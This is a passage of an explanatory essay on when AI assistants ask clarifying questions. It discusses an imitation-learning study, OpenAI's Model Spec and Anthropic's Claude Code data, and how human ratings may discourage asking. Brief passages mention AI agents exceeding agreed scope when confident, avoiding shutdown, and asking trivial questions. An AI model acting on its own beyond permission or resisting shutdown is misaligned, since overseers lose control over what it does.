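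The gain from 14.0% to 16.1% is small. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test questions, each score varied by about one percentage point. They report a much narrower margin of error because they divide that variation by the square root of the number of resamples, but the result doesn't measure the uncertainty from using a limited set of test questions.

The model also asked too rarely. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the earlier 44.6% figure a "false omission rate". The term normally means the share of direct answers that went to vague questions, but they explain the figure as the share of vague questions that the model failed to ask about. They attribute these failures to the training data, in which direct answers to clear questions far outnumbered clarifying questions.

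This experiment took its aim from assistance games but trained the model by imitation. Krasheninnikov and colleagues present imitation as an advantage, because an assistant trained by reinforcement learning would need a correct prior and a correct model of the user, as Carey had pointed out. With imitation, the human demonstrators decide when to ask, though the model will also copy their faults.

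They hoped to bring the alignment and language-modelling communities closer together. They say the formal equivalence between assistance and POMDP dialogue systems is trivial to show. They also concede that someone might have used a similar method anyway, just to make a better product. This makes the influence of assistance games hard to trace, since a company that had never heard of them would still have a commercial reason to train its assistant to ask.

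### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI has published rules for its models' behaviour since 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) states that in a real-time conversation, a model should ask instead of guessing when the request is "markedly unclear". In its example, a user wants help writing a Valentine's card to her husband. The preferred reply asks for good memories from the past year, while the worse one is a finished card full of general sentiments. The request has only one reading, but it leaves out details only the user knows.

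A later version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the model more alternatives to asking. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should offer an answer that works under several interpretations or make a safe guess, while stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. It should assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. When other software will read the output, the model should go ahead despite some ambiguity, because nobody is there to answer a question.

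OpenAI's rules are stricter for agents. A model should lean towards checking before an action with serious consequences if the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not". Before a long task, the user and the model should agree on what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks an assistant to book a business trip to London. The assistant lists the flights, hotel, transfers and a $4,000 budget, and asks once whether everything is right. OpenAI warns that if users have to confirm trivial actions, they may get used to approving every request automatically.

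OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date the rules on agreed scope to September 2025, after the release of ChatGPT Agent. The summaries of later updates, up to August 2026, list no changes to the guidance on asking, but the August update included some small changes that its summary doesn't describe.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic also argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

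Parts of OpenAI's rules resemble the theories in earlier sections. The rules tell an agent to minimise the expected irreversible loss from a misunderstanding, which is close to a value-of-information calculation. They also include stating an assumption before going on, as SHRDLU sometimes did. The rules also cover the case on which the theories differ most, a clear request that the user may regret. If a user asks for help with a resignation letter but has said that a stable income is a priority, OpenAI wants the assistant to point out the conflict before drafting the letter. Once the user understands the concern, the assistant should respect their decision.

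In other respects, OpenAI's rules depart from assistance games by requiring the restraint that Russell hoped would follow from a machine's uncertainty. An agent must stay within the agreed scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's best interest, and it must not make avoiding shutdown one of its goals. A machine in an assistance game defers only when it expects the person to benefit, so it may act without permission if it is confident enough.

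The influences OpenAI does name are mostly practical. OpenAI said the 2024 draft drew on existing internal documents, its research and experience, and advice from domain experts. For the rules on scope, it cites the principle of least privilege from software security, which gives a program only the access it needs. It also compares an agreed scope to the one a consulting firm submits to a client. Neither comparison comes from research on conversation or from assistance games.

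Some of the language comes from alignment. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes someone's files. It lists this under the risk of "misaligned goals" and recommends clarifying questions as one remedy. That classification is weak evidence of where the remedy came from.

A citation or early drafts could show that a theory influenced a published rule, but a resemblance shows only that the two are compatible. A single origin is also unlikely here. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of people have contributed text, and that much of it condenses earlier work on behaviour, safety and policy.

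The rules are also an imperfect guide to what the models do. OpenAI usually writes them to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and it acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow them. Models can also acquire a habit without a rule. For example, earlier models had to be told to show their working on hard calculations, while later ones learned to do so through reinforcement learning. Models may likewise have picked up some of the habit of asking before anyone wrote a guideline about it, because the human writing they learn from contains many examples of people asking each other what they mean.

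### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic is more explicit about training. It states in its February 2026 study of Claude Code that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. It gives safety as the reason, arguing that a model that recognises its own uncertainty and acts on it complements outside safeguards such as permission systems. This is close to the alignment argument for asking, but Anthropic doesn't credit assistance games or any other source for the practice.

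In the study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more often on harder tasks, but Claude's stops to ask increased faster. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty.

That is one possible explanation. Another is that complex tasks involve more decisions, so a system that asked about a fixed share of its decisions would stop more often on them without judging its uncertainty any better. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that the results may be affected by product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it starts work.

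In Anthropic's breakdown, only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude also stopped to offer choices, seek approval, gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), and request missing credentials or access (12%).

The breakdown covers all tasks together, so it doesn't show which kinds of stop became more common as tasks got harder. The increase could come from extra choices and requests for access as well as from vague instructions.

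Users' reasons for interrupting Claude suggest that it also missed some opportunities to ask. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Asking first might have made some of these interruptions unnecessary, but others will have been about mistakes that no question would have prevented.

Claude assigned all these labels. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying conversations, but they checked the method against internal data where they could. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026 and cover one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Programmers can test the results, so they may be more willing than other users to let an agent go ahead and correct its work afterwards.

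The study is good evidence that Claude, a widely used assistant, asks questions and that its developer, Anthropic, wants it to. It doesn't isolate the effect of training Claude to ask, which would require Anthropic to compare Claude with an otherwise identical model without that training.

### Do human ratings discourage questions?

Another argument is that the usual way of training assistants discourages them from asking questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's possible replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A direct answer is useful at once, but a question helps only after the user answers it, and a rater who sees only the model's next reply may never see that benefit.

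Even raters who judge the outcomes correctly can push a model towards guessing. Suppose 70% of users who ask to return a shirt mean the blue one and the rest mean the white one. As before, returning the right shirt is worth 10, returning the wrong one is worth −20, and asking a question subtracts 1.

| What the user meant | Guess "blue" | Ask first | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue shirt (70%) | 10 | 9 | Guess, by 1 |
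| White shirt (30%) | −20 | 9 | Ask, by 29 |
| Average | 1 | 9 | Ask, by 8 |

If each rater has one shirt in mind and picks the better reply, the guess wins 70% of the comparisons, although asking is much better on average. The comparisons record which reply each rater prefers but not by how much. A model trained to give the reply that wins most often would learn to guess.

The test results in earlier sections fit this argument, since language models often recognised ambiguous questions but hardly ever asked about them. But a model can ask too little even when human ratings played no part in its training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a GPT-3 model by imitation, and it asked too little until they removed most of the direct answers from its training data. A shortage of examples of asking can therefore produce the same behaviour, so the fact that a model rarely asks doesn't show that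 ratings are the cause.

Developers can also tell raters to reward questions. OpenAI intended its 2024 rules as guidelines for the people who work on human feedback. A rater who followed the Valentine's card example would prefer the reply that asks for memories, so the effect of human feedback depends partly on raters' instructions.

Another remedy is to rate whole conversations. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest training a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output, to score how well an assistant finds out what a user wants and provides it. Raters would then see whether a question led to a better answer. They would also need to score how much better the answer was, or frequent small annoyances could still outweigh rare but serious mistakes.

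The argument is therefore plausible for ratings of single replies, but it doesn't apply to human feedback in general. A direct test would give three copies of one model the same unclear requests. It would train the first copy on ratings of its first replies, the second on ratings of complete conversations, and the third on no ratings. If only the first copy asked for clarification less often than the third, the cause would be how developers collect ratings, not the use of human feedback itself.
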